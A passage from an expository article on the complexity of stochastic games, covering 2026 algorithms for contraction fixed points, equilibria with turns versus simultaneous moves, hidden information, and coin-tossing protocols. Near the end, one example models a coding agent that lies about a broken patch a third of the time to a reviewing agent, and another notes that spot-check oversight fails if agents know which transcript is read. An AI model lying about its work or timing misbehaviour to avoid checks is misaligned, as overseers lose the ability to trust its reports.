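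The simplest way to find the fixed point is to start with a guess and keep updating it. In the snowball fight with the coin toss, a first guess of 0 becomes 0.5, 0.571, 0.583, 0.5854 and then 0.5857, which is within 0.0001 of the answer. Without the coin toss, k updates give k/(k + 1), so getting within a millionth of the true value, 1, takes about a million updates. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) explains that the number of updates can grow like (1/γ) log(1/ε). If play stops with probability γ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ per round, that is over 10³⁰ updates, although γ takes only about a hundred bits to write down.

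The fixed point also gives a neater certificate than a table of moves. For a turn-based game, it is a list of short fractions that anyone can check by applying the update once. Only one list is unchanged by the update, so each answer has exactly one valid proof of this kind. The list for the snowball fight, however, contains 2 − √2, which cannot be written as a fraction.

### Shrinking a box

*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, October 2026) replaced repeated updating with a search. With a single state, the search is ordinary bisection, because the true value lies in the direction that the update moves the guess. With several states, this test can mislead, since one state's guess may rise only because another's is too high.

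The algorithm keeps a range for each state that contains the state's true value. In each round, it cuts an eighth off one end of every range. A cut goes wrong only if the true value lies in the eighth removed, so the algorithm needs reliable directions about which end to cut only for states whose true value is near one end. For the others, it can cut either end. Each round leaves seven-eighths of the width, so 104 rounds shrink every range from a width of 1 to less than a millionth.

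Most of the algorithm is devoted to finding which end of a range to cut. It divides the states into those with narrow ranges and those with wide ones. It holds one group at the middle of its ranges while it solves the other as a smaller problem of the same kind, then swaps the groups and combines the results. The resulting directions are reliable only when a true value is extremely close to an end. To make them reliable across a whole eighth, the algorithm repeats the procedure on many altered boxes and takes a majority vote. The voting scheme comes from AdaBoost, a machine-learning method that builds a good classifier out of many weak ones.

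Since d states allow only about log₂ d halvings, the total time is at most

$$\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(\log^2 d)}.$$

The exponent matters more than the base, which is roughly the number of binary digits the analyst asks for. Earlier in 2026, Feodorov and Haslebacher had used a decomposition theorem by Chen and colleagues to reach an exponent of √d · log d. For a million states, ignoring constants, that is about 20,000, compared with about 400 for log² d.

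The new bound is still enormous. With 1,024 states, 1,000 binary digits of accuracy and all constants set to 1, it comes to 10³⁰⁰ steps. If every state offers two moves, there are only about 10³⁰⁸ tables to try, so the bound hardly improves on brute force at this size and helps only in much larger games.

Soleymani and Farina's method approximates the values of discounted games with simultaneous moves and solves turn-based games exactly. The value of a turn-based game is a fraction whose denominator is at most some known N. Two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/N² apart, so a close enough approximation can be rounded to the exact value. A game with simultaneous moves can have an irrational value, such as 2 − √2, which this rounding can't recover.

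OpenAI's preprint with the quasipolynomial bound for turn-based games appeared the same month. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems overnight. According to Soleymani and Farina, OpenAI's game algorithms rely on the fact that raising a guess never lowers any updated value, whereas their own method needs only contraction, or even the weaker condition that updates never push two lists further apart. OpenAI's bound is smaller, but it covers only games with turns. Fortnow also pointed out that none of the October results helps settle whether P equals NP. Membership in NP ∩ coNP therefore still doesn't guarantee a polynomial algorithm.

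### Polynomial time, seven weeks later

On 24 November OpenAI released a new algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts explains why it mattered in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Earlier fast methods were only "weakly" polynomial, meaning they could need more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem had more digits. In a strongly polynomial method, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

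Lu and colleagues used a search procedure from that paper to find approximate fixed points. The procedure treats a list of guesses as prices and keeps a weighted pool of hypotheses about where the fixed point lies. After each trial, it changes the weights according to whether the update pushes each guess up or down. The pool is far too large to list, so the algorithm stores it in groups whose members have equal weight. They proved that the algorithm finds an approximate fixed point in time polynomial in the number of states and the number of digits.

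In October, Soleymani and Farina had written that such an algorithm would give polynomial-time solutions for simple stochastic games, turn-based parity games and turn-based games with long-run average payoffs. It would also approximate the values of Shapley's simultaneous games in polynomial time. Both consequences now follow. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, listed a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information among the advances of that week. Asadi and Chatterjee, in a paper also from November, still call this a major open problem, but that description is out of date.

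None of this gives engineers a practical program yet. Lu and colleagues bound the number of trials by a quantity that grows like d⁶⁰, which is 10⁶⁰ for ten states. They were proving that a polynomial bound exists and did not try to keep the exponent small.

The older methods may already work well in practice. Soleymani and Farina cite recent proofs that turn-based games without chance can be solved in polynomial time on average after small random changes to their payoffs. A model built from measured quantities is therefore unlikely to be one of the hard cases, though a model with exact round numbers could be an exception.

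The main theorem of Lu and colleagues concerns strongly polynomial time. Suppose a turn-based game has k chance positions, and N measures the number of positions and possible moves. They find exact values and a best table for each player in

$$N^{O(2^k)}$$

operations, however many digits the rewards and probabilities have. They remove the chance positions one at a time:

1. Replace a chance position with an end point that pays an unknown amount x.
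2. Run the algorithm for the smaller game with x left as a letter. Sooner or later it has to know whether some expression ax + b is positive.
3. Solve the smaller game separately with x = −b/a. Compare x with the average value of the positions that could have followed the chance position. If the average is higher, the true x is higher too, which settles the sign.
4. Return to the main run and continue to the next such comparison.

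Each comparison can require solving the smaller game completely, so every chance position roughly squares the running time. Squaring doubles the exponent, so ten chance positions multiply the exponent by about a thousand. The method therefore suits protocols in which chance enters at only one or two points, such as a random draw for who moves first. With no chance positions, it solves games with long-run average payoffs in strongly polynomial time.

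### Open-ended simultaneous games

In a game without discounting, where the goal is to reach a target eventually or to do well on average in the long run, the analyst could add a very small stopping probability γ and solve the resulting discounted game instead. A γ with polynomially many digits is small enough if the game is turn-based. For concurrent games, Asadi and Chatterjee note that the known approximation uses a γ as small as one over a doubly exponential number, which takes exponentially many digits to write. A method whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits would therefore take time exponential in the size of the game.

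In Purgatory, the value of the first terrace is 1. Suppose an analyst guesses 0.9 and chooses guesses for the other six terraces that the update leaves unchanged. The update then changes the first terrace's guess by only about 10⁻¹²⁸, so any ordinary program would report that the calculation had converged, even though the answer is wrong by 0.1. Each additional terrace roughly squares this change, so with eight terraces it would be about 10⁻²⁵⁶.

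The same tiny numbers long blocked attempts to prove an answer correct. The natural proof is a near-optimal strategy, but the patience results imply that writing one out can take exponential space. A 2004 paper claimed that the gap problem for reaching a target is in NP ∩ coNP, but in 2008 Etessami and Yannakakis found that its proof was wrong. Later researchers wrote the probabilities in a compact floating-point form, but checking a strategy written this way required the ability to solve NP problems.

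Asadi and Chatterjee have removed that requirement. They place approximation in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have an answer and in which a computer can quickly check any proposed answer. The gap problem is in NP ∩ coNP, as the 2004 paper had said. They proved this first for discounted games with γ extremely close to 0, then extended it to targets and long-run averages. So someone who has an approximate value can give an auditor a short proof of it, even if the strategy behind it is too long to write down. Finding the value may still take exponential time.

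The table shows the best results as of early December 2026.

| Game | Exact value | Value to within ε |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-based, fixed number of chance positions | Strongly polynomial | Strongly polynomial |
| Turn-based, any number of chance positions | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Concurrent, discounted | At least as hard as comparing sums of square roots | Polynomial |
| Concurrent, reaching a target or long-run average | PosSLP-hard, in ∃ℝ ∩ co-∃ℝ | In TFNP, gap problem in NP ∩ coNP |

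The difference in the exact column is unlikely to go away, because it comes from the values themselves. It also matters least in practice, because a designer who knows that an attacker succeeds with probability between 0.58578 and 0.58579 doesn't need the exact value with its square root.

For approximate solutions, turns have a proven advantage only over open-ended concurrent games, and even that may not last. The only lower bound Asadi and Chatterjee give for approximating those games is that they are at least as hard as simple stochastic games. Simple stochastic games now have a polynomial algorithm, so that bound is no longer evidence of difficulty. Nobody has found a polynomial method for the open-ended concurrent case, or a good reason to think one is impossible.

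A designer can also discount a concurrent game by giving each round a small chance of ending play. This sometimes changes the game much less than imposing turns would. In hide-or-run, if each quiet round carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that night falls and Bertrand loses, his value drops from 1 to 100/101, whereas moving first in plain view would reduce it to 0. But in Purgatory, the same daily risk cuts Dante's chance of escape from 1 to about 0.07, because his near-optimal strategies take so long. The effect of even a small stopping probability therefore needs to be computed before it is assumed to be harmless.

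### Too many transcripts to list

All these bounds count states, and for language models that is a serious limitation. If the state is the transcript, an exchange of 1,000 tokens (the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time) over a vocabulary of 50,000 has

$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}$$

possible transcripts. An algorithm that spent a single step on each would never finish, and neither would one that merely read the list. At this scale it makes no difference whether the algorithm is polynomial, or whether the agents take turns.

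Board games run into the same problem much earlier. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) puts Texas hold 'em poker at 10¹⁶⁴ possible states and Stratego, a board game in which players can't identify each other's pieces, at 10⁵³⁵. Programs can play such games well without listing the states. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that reached a vastly superhuman level for a few thousand dollars by learning from games against itself and searching ahead during play.

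A program can play at a superhuman level without having solved the game. Its record of wins shows how it does against the opponents it has met, while the value of a game is defined against the most damaging opponent possible. One reply that beats a strategy is enough to show that the strategy is weak, but no number of wins can show that it is safe, because that requires ruling out every reply that would beat it.

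The usual way to get a guarantee is to shrink the game to a small set of states. In the counter game, a player needs to know only how many counters remain and whose turn it is. A pile of 100 therefore gives about 200 states, even though about 5.7 × 10²⁰ different sequences of moves empty it. *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (2024) points out that an algorithm polynomial in the size of the full tree of moves is not efficient in any useful sense when the tree is exponentially larger than the set of states.

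Merging histories is safe only if they leave the players with the same options and prospects. With counters, it is easy to see when they do. But a judge in a debate might react to any phrase in the transcript, so an analyst can't trust any summary of it in the same way.

Shared files are easier to analyse. If twelve files can each be free, locked or corrupted, there are 3¹², or 531,441, states. If an attacker and a defender each have five actions, one update covers about 13 million combinations of state and actions. With turns, the analyst only has to take maxima and minima, while simultaneous moves require solving a small linear program at each state, which is slower but well within the reach of an ordinary computer. If play stops after a fixed number of rounds, the analyst needs only one update per round, and either protocol is manageable.

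The larger risk is that the twelve-file model omits something the agents can do, such as restoring an old copy or persuading another agent to release its lock, and imposing turns would not fix that.

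## Do turns still help when agents have secrets or partly shared goals?

The fast algorithms for turn-based games assume that two players want opposite things and that each sees what the other has done. The bike sale in *Project Deal* met neither condition, since both agents wanted a deal and neither could read the other's instructions about price. Turns still help when goals are partly shared, provided that play has a deadline or the agents can use the round number. Hidden information is a bigger problem because it can make an alternating protocol work like a simultaneous one.

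### Equilibria instead of values

*Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels, 2010) describes a couple who want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Hearing Bach together is worth 2 to the Bach lover and 1 to the other, hearing Stravinsky together is worth the reverse, and going to different concerts is worth 0 to both. This game has no single value, because the best choice for each depends on what the other is likely to do.

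Theorists look instead for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Write V<sub>i</sub> for player i's expected payoff, σ for the whole set of strategies and σ<sub>−i</sub> for everyone's strategy except player i's. In an ε-approximate equilibrium,

$$V_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - V_i(\sigma) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

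for every player i and every alternative strategy σ<sub>i</sub>′. The concert game has three exact equilibria. Both go to Bach, or both go to Stravinsky, or each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. In the third they meet only 4/9 of the time and each gets 2/3 on average.

If they choose in turn, the first picks their favourite and the second follows. So the order settles which equilibrium they reach, and it favours the first mover, whereas in matching pennies it favours the second. Kuhn proved in 1950 that every finite turn-based game with perfect information has an equilibrium in pure strategies, which backward induction finds. (Ties can still leave several answers. A player who is indifferent between two moves may be choosing between very different results for everyone else.)

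Turns can also make an equilibrium much easier to compute here. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) point out in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* that when the number of rounds is fixed, backward induction finds an equilibrium of a turn-based game in polynomial time, whereas finding one with simultaneous moves is PPAD-hard, even for two players and a single round.

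PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. The defining problem is like searching a maze with an astronomical number of rooms. Each room has at most one way in and one way out, and a short program computes any room's neighbours. The searcher starts in a room with a way out but no way in, and has to find another room where a path begins or ends. Following the path from the first room always leads to one, but could take exponentially many steps. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would solve every problem in the class quickly, and nobody has found one.

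The algorithms that AI systems found in 2026 have not changed this. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude that give faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, and notes that PPAD problems could still take nearly exponential time. If they do, approximation doesn't always help either. When two players move once, simultaneously, polynomial algorithms can get within about 0.31 of an equilibrium on a scale from 0 to 1. But Deng and colleagues proved that, in that case, for any fixed tolerance below 1, even 0.99, there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial algorithm works.

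### When play has no last round

Without a deadline, turns lose much of this advantage. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) cites an example by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman in which each of two players controls one state and has two moves there. In a version with concrete numbers, agents A and B share a task, and whichever agent holds it either keeps it or hands it over.

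- If A keeps it, A scores 1. If A hands it over, B scores 3.
- If B keeps it, B scores 1 and A scores 3. If B hands it over, nobody scores.

After each round, play stops with probability 1/4. The agents take turns in the sense that only the holder has a choice, and both see everything. Yet no table of definite moves is stable. If both always keep the task, A does better by handing it over. If A hands it over and B keeps it, B does better by handing it over too. If both hand it over, A does better by keeping it. If A keeps it and B hands it over, B does better by keeping it too.

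In a stationary strategy, an agent uses the same probabilities whenever play returns to a state. This game's only stationary equilibrium requires both agents to randomise, with A handing the task over with probability 2/3 and B with probability 5/12. If the game were zero-sum, taking turns would have guaranteed each agent an optimal table that lists one action for each state, with no randomness.

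Finding such equilibria is hard in general. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that approximating a stationary Nash equilibrium to within some constant ε is PPAD-hard, even if only two players take turns and play stops with probability 1/2 after every round. Such a game lasts two rounds on average, so the difficulty doesn't come from long play.

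Their proof builds a game out of a circuit whose wires carry numbers between 0 and 1 and can form loops. The circuit's gates relate these numbers, and the problem is to find numbers that approximately satisfy every gate. Each wire becomes a state in the game, and its number becomes the probability that the player there chooses the first of two moves. Jin and colleagues, who independently proved hardness for games with many players, describe a gate that copies a number. A third player scores more by moving to whichever state, the original or the copy, has the higher probability of its first move. If the original's probability is higher, the player who controls the copy loses points and responds by playing the first move there more often. If the copy's is higher, the incentive reverses, so play settles only when the two probabilities match.

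The constant-ε result of Daskalakis and colleagues requires that no player can gain by deviating, whatever state play starts from. For the weaker requirement that no player can gain on average over the possible starting states, Daskalakis and colleagues had to assume the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) formulates this as the claim that satisfying all but a small fraction of the gates in such a circuit is already PPAD-hard. OpenAI has since proved the conjecture in a preprint that Deng and colleagues cite, so meeting the weaker requirement is hard too.

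Hansen and Nie showed that the two-player problem is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is PPAD-hard and also belongs to PPAD. They showed that it is hard for any tolerance ε below about 0.0006, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A designer might accept a protocol in which no agent can gain more than 0.01 by deviating, and this hardness result doesn't cover that case. With three players, the only stationary equilibrium can involve irrational probabilities even though the players take turns. With four, finding a stationary equilibrium exactly is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, a difficulty that arises in two-player zero-sum games only when moves are simultaneous.

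### What makes equilibria easy to find again

The simplest remedy is to let strategies depend on the round number. If the task-sharing game has a deadline, an analyst can work backwards from it. With one round left, both agents would keep the task. With two left, A would hand it over and B would keep it. With three left, both would hand it over. With four left, A would keep it and B would hand it over, and with five left, both would keep it again. The plan keeps changing however far back the analyst goes, but it contains no randomness and takes very little work to compute.

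The same plan can work for a game without a deadline, because play beyond some point hardly affects the payoffs. If play stops with probability 1/2 after each round, everything after round 20 carries about a millionth of the total weight, so the analyst can solve the first 20 rounds by working backwards and let the agents do anything afterwards. With a stopping probability of 1/1,000, reaching the same weight takes about 13,800 rounds, which is still manageable. An auditor then has a longer table to read, with a separate entry for each state in each round.

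Jin and colleagues identify two other cases in which turn-based equilibria are easy to compute. In the first, the number of states is fixed. In the second, each player controls one state and receives rewards only there, and the rewards are all positive or all negative. Games of the second kind have an equilibrium in pure strategies, and players reach an approximate one by repeatedly switching to better moves. But these games rule out most cooperation between agents, since an agent can't be rewarded for anything that happens on another's turn.

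A designer can also settle for a weaker equilibrium, called a coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of moves at random from a distribution everyone knows, and tells each player its own move. No player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and play its own strategy. In the concert game, the mediator could toss a coin and send both people to the same concert. Each then gets 1.5 on average, compared with 2/3 when they randomise separately. A program that coordinates AI agents could easily be the mediator.

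For a single round of simultaneous moves, linear programming quickly finds a coarse correlated equilibrium. Over many rounds, backward induction finds one in polynomial time if a trusted mediator's recommendations can depend on the round number. This works whether or not the players take turns, so a designer with such a mediator and a round counter has little computational reason to impose turns.

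Turns can even remove the benefit of the mediator, because when only one player acts at each state, there are no simultaneous choices to coordinate. Daskalakis and colleagues use this to show that stationary coarse correlated equilibria coincide with stationary Nash equilibria in turn-based games, so they are just as hard to find.

That raised the possibility that alternation itself was causing the difficulty. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*. They studied games in which both players' moves affect the rewards but one player alone determines the next state, so the two equilibrium concepts no longer coincide. Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in these games is still PPAD-complete. The problem becomes easy if the players can share a random seed drawn once at the start, which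 links their behaviour across states and visits. For two-player games with turns, *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* gives an efficient method that uses a mediator whose recommendations depend on the history of play.

| What the designer looks for | With turns | With simultaneous moves |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, fixed number of rounds | Polynomial | PPAD-hard |
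| Nash equilibrium, stationary strategies | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium, round number allowed | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium, stationary strategies | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |

These results assume that the analyst knows the rules of the game. For agents that have to learn the rules by playing, Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a coarse correlated equilibrium after a polynomial number of trial runs. But with 100 states, five actions, a stopping probability of 1/10 and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ runs, ignoring constants and logarithms. The equilibrium is also weak, because a player may want to deviate once it sees its recommended action. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that people often credit learning through self-play with reaching the stronger kind, in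 which no player would want to deviate even after seeing its recommended action.

### Asking for a particular equilibrium

A designer usually wants an equilibrium with a good outcome, not just any equilibrium. Ummels illustrates this with a variant of the dining philosophers, a classic problem about sharing resources. Five agents sit in a ring with one lock between each pair of neighbours, and an agent can work only while it holds the locks on both sides. One lock, chosen at random, is broken. The two agents next to it can never work, so each agent has at most a 3/5 chance beforehand of being able to work. The designer wants a protocol that gives every agent that chance, and in which an agent that loses out can't gain by sabotaging the others.

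No general method can answer questions of this kind, even if the agents take turns and see everything. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2009) proves that no program can correctly determine, for every turn-based game with several players, whether the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies in which a given player wins with probability 1. The problem remains undecidable if the strategies have to use finite memory. The 2009 paper left mixed strategies open, but *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) proves that the problem is still undecidable when they are allowed.

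The question becomes decidable if every strategy must be stationary. Ummels and Wojtczak show that this version is in PSPACE, and in NP if the strategies must also be pure, though both versions are at least as hard as any problem in NP. In two-player zero-sum games with turns, a player can do just as well with a stationary strategy, which ignores the past. But ignoring the past can leave players much worse off when there are several of them, because an agreement often holds only if the others remember who broke it. Ummels gives a turn-based game without discounting that has no stationary equilibrium.

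Later work has looked for easier versions of the problem by changing how players treat risk. *Finding equilibria* (2025) shows that the problem stays undecidable under a standard economic model of risk aversion, but can be solved in polynomial time if every player judges a gamble only by its best possible result, an assumption few designers would want to use to certify a system. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) confirms that under the standard model the problem is decidable only if players are restricted to stationary or similarly simple strategies.

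The theorems rule out a general tool that takes any description of several agents and reports whether a good equilibrium exists, but an analyst can still settle particular cases. The analyst can always search a protocol exhaustively if it has a fixed length and a modest number of states, and can easily check a proposed equilibrium if its strategies are simple.

### A hidden turn is a simultaneous move

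Everything so far has assumed that players see each other's moves. In matching pennies with visible turns, the second player has four pure strategies, because it can choose a reply to heads and a separate reply to tails. One of the four always wins. Now let the first player put its coin under a cup before the second chooses. The steps still happen in order:

1. The first player places its coin, heads or tails.
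2. The second player knows that a coin is there but not which side is up, so it can't reply to heads and tails differently. Only two pure strategies remain: show heads or show tails.
3. They lift the cup and compare.

Each player now has two strategies, with the same payoffs as in the simultaneous game, so the value is again 1/2. A record of the game would show perfect alternation.

The same construction works for any game with simultaneous moves. After each state, it adds one intermediate state for every move player 1 could make, and player 2 can't tell these states apart. Player 1 moves first, player 2 replies without knowing that move, and the two moves together determine the next state as before. The earlier model of twelve shared files, with 531,441 states and five actions each, grows to about 3.2 million states. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, in *Randomness for Free*, call the result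 "concurrency for free" because simultaneous moves add nothing new to turn-based games that already include hidden information. Any difficulty of concurrent games therefore also arises in turn-based games with hidden moves.

Chatterjee and colleagues also worked out when a player in a two-player zero-sum game needs to randomise:

| What the players can see | With turns | With simultaneous moves |
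|---|---|---|
| Both always know the state | Pure strategies are enough | Mixed strategies can be necessary |
| Only one always knows it | Mixed strategies can be necessary | Mixed strategies can be necessary |
| Neither always knows it | Mixed strategies can be necessary | Mixed strategies can be necessary |

Turns make a difference only in the top row. The example for the second row is much like the two-window snowball game, except that the players take turns. One player secretly picks one of two states, and the other has to pick the matching action without knowing which state it was.

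The one exception is an agent with no opponent, where everything else in the system follows fixed rules, including fixed probabilities. Pure strategies are enough for such an agent, even when it sees only part of the state. An agent working with ordinary software can therefore be deterministic without losing anything, but the argument no longer applies once another agent adapts to its behaviour.

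Hidden information also makes some basic safety questions undecidable. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this for games in which one player always knows the state, the other doesn't, and chance plays no part. No algorithm can decide in general whether a player can ensure, with probability 1, that the system enters bad states only finitely many times. Nor can any algorithm decide in general whether a player has any chance of making the system keep returning to a good state forever. If both players see everything and take turns, an algorithm can answer both questions.

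Their proof starts from undecidability results by Baier and colleagues and replaces chance with randomness that the players generate themselves. If two players secretly choose heads or tails and then compare, their choices are as likely to match as not, provided at least one of them chose at random. So removing all randomness from a protocol's rules doesn't make it easier to analyse if the agents can still hide moves from each other.

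The undecidability arises because play can go on forever, so limiting the number of rounds removes it. Two-player zero-sum games with hidden information and a fixed length can be solved in time polynomial in the size of their tree of moves, provided the players have perfect recall, meaning that they remember everything they have seen and done. Garrido-Merchán notes that the problem is NP-hard without perfect recall. Language-model agents often lack perfect recall, since many systems cut or summarise old messages when a conversation gets long.

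### What language-model agents hide

Agents built from language models usually have several kinds of secrets. They may have private instructions, such as a reservation price, which is the worst price a buyer or seller will accept. They may also reason privately at length before each message and use tools whose results nobody else sees. Making the agents take turns sets the order of their messages but doesn't reveal any of these secrets.

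Turns fail most clearly when agents can act privately. Suppose two coding agents like Carlini's, each with its own copy of the files, had to post progress reports in strict alternation. If the first edits a function and doesn't mention it, the second makes its own edit without knowing, as if they had acted at the same moment. The reports would make the system look turn-based even though the edits, which are what matter, are concurrent.

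Private knowledge can have a similar effect even when every message is visible. Suppose a coding agent has privately found out whether its patch works, and both possibilities are equally likely. It reports to a reviewing agent, which then accepts the report or runs a test. The coder's score, which is the reviewer's loss, follows the payoffs of a simple poker bluff:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer tests |
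|---|---|---|
| **Coder says a working patch works** | +1 | +2 |
| **Coder says a broken patch works** | +1 | −2 |
| **Coder admits that the patch is broken** | −1 | −1 |

If the reviewer tested every claim of success, the coder would never lie, and testing would be a waste. If the reviewer accepted every claim, the coder would always lie. At equilibrium, the coder lies about one broken patch in three, the reviewer tests two claims in three, and the coder's expected payoff is 1/3.

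The value would still be 1/3 if the two agents decided simultaneously, because the reviewer's decision matters only when the coder claims success, and the reviewer can decide in advance what to do in that case. If the reviewer had to announce its decision first, it would promise to test every claim, and the coder would average 1/2.

Suppose instead that the coder must attach the test log to its report, and the reviewer can trust the log. The coder then gains nothing by lying, the reviewer can accept every honest claim without running a test, and the value falls to 0. Neither agent needs to randomise any more, although they still speak in the same order.

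## What is lost when one system must move first?

Attaching the test log removed the coder's chance to bluff, which was worth 1/3 of a point to it. Visible turns often shift points between players in this way. An agent that moves first where others can see can't keep its choice secret, but in some games it can decide the outcome before anyone else acts.

### A random choice that the opponent can see

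Suppose a network defender can run one of two detection programs. Program A catches only attack A, which does 10 units of damage. Program B catches only attack B, which does 5. If the attacker can see which program is running, it launches the attack that program misses. The defender's best option is to run A and accept 5 units of damage every time. Choosing by coin toss doesn't help, as in matching pennies, and here it would raise the average damage to 7.5.

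If the choice stays hidden, the defender can run A with probability x. Attack A then does 10(1 − x) units of damage on average, and attack B does 5x. These are equal at x = 2/3, where either attack does about 3.3. Making the defender move first, in view of the attacker, therefore adds about 1.7 units of damage per round.

In *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2018) analysed larger games of this kind, in which a defender picks a library of detectors each round while an attacker picks an attack. They say the game is only meaningful if both choose at once, since otherwise whoever moves second wins easily. Likewise, in their model of radio jamming, an attacker who can see the user's channel jams it. But a user who secretly picks one of four equally good channels at random gets through three times in four.

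Spot checks on AI agents depend on the same kind of secrecy. An overseer that can read only one transcript in twenty may still deter misbehaviour in all of them, but not if the agents know beforehand which one it will read.

A player loses nothing by showing its move if its best strategy is a single fixed move. An analyst can check this before imposing turns by comparing what the player can guarantee with a fixed move and with a hidden random one.

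### When moving first is an advantage

In a zero-sum game, it never helps to move first when the other player can see the move. It can help a lot when the players' interests partly coincide, as it did for the concert-goer who chose first. Suppose the simultaneous game has a pure-strategy equilibrium in which the second player's move is its only best reply to the first player's. The first mover can then play its part of that equilibrium and rely on the second player to respond with the other part. If there are several such equilibria, the first mover can pick the one it likes best, so it gets at least as much as it would there.

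The game of chicken illustrates this power. Two agents want to run jobs on the same machine. Each can either press by starting its full job or yield by running a smaller version. If both press, the machine crashes.

| | Agent 2 yields | Agent 2 presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent 1 presses** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

With simultaneous moves there are two pure equilibria, and in each of them one agent presses while the other yields. Nothing in the rules tells two identical agents which of them should yield. The only equilibrium that treats them alike is a mixed one, in which each presses with a probability p that makes pressing and yielding equally good:

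$$4(1-p) = 3(1-p) + p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \tfrac12.$$

Each agent then scores 2 on average, and the machine crashes a quarter of the time.

With turns, the first agent presses. The second gets 1 by yielding and 0 by pressing, so it yields. The machine therefore never crashes, and the combined score rises from 4 to 5. But the split is less fair, because the first agent gets 4 and the second only 1, which is less than it averaged before.

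Moving first has this effect only if the move is visible and can't be undone. An agent's announcement that it will press doesn't count as a move if it can still back down.

An agent can also get the same power without going first, if the others expect it to go ahead whatever they do. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) gives an example with three cars at an intersection, where the middle car's path crosses both of the others. A car that gets through safely scores 5, and one that waits for it scores −5. In the equilibrium with the highest total, the middle car waits, and the scores are 5, −5 and 5. If its driver is reckless and rates a three-way crash at −4.5, slightly better than waiting, the other two cars wait in the best equilibrium, and the scores are −5, 5 and −5. Simultaneous moves therefore remove only the advantage that comes from the order,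 and don't guarantee equal standing.

A designer who wants turns in the chicken game can make them fairer by tossing a coin to decide who goes first. Each agent's expected payoff is then 2.5, and there are no crashes. If the game repeats, the agents could alternate who goes first, although each might save its most valuable jobs for the rounds in which it does.

A mediator can do slightly better. It picks one of three results with equal probability: both agents yield, only agent 1 presses, or only agent 2 presses. It then tells each agent only its own move. An agent told to press knows that the other will yield, so it gets 4 by obeying and 3 by disobeying. An agent told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to press or yield. It averages 2 whether it obeys or not, so it has no reason to disobey. The advice must be private because an agent told to yield would press if it knew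 the other was also going to yield.

| Protocol | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, each presses half the time | 2 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Agent 1 moves first in view | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin decides who moves first | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Private advice from a mediator | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 |

The last two protocols need randomness that neither agent controls. If one program runs both agents, it can supply the randomness. Agents with different owners may have no program that both trust, in which case they have to generate the randomness together.

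### A coin toss by telephone

Two parties with unlimited computing power can't produce a fair coin toss just by exchanging messages. Suppose Alice wants heads, Bob wants tails, and their messages determine the result. This is a finite turn-based game with perfect information, so either Alice can force heads or Bob can force tails. Maji and Wang also compare coin tossing to zero-sum games. Visible turns make such a game easy to analyse because one player always has a winning strategy, but that is also why the coin can't be fair.

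Even when a winning strategy exists, it may be too hard to compute. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) uses this to make a coin toss work over the phone. In its example, Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car, but neither trusts the other to report the result honestly. They first agree on a function f that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and that never gives the same result for two different numbers.

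1. Alice picks a random whole number x and sends f(x).
2. Bob guesses whether x is even or odd.
3. Alice sends x. Bob computes f(x) and checks that it matches what she sent before. He gets the car if he guessed right.

Alice fixes x before she hears Bob's guess, and Bob guesses before he knows x, so they are playing matching pennies even though their messages alternate.

The function also has to hide whether x is even. A function can be hard to reverse and still reveal this, and Blum warned that functions that reveal nothing might not exist. The actual protocol therefore relies on square roots. Bob multiplies two secret primes to get n, and Alice sends the remainder when x² is divided by n.

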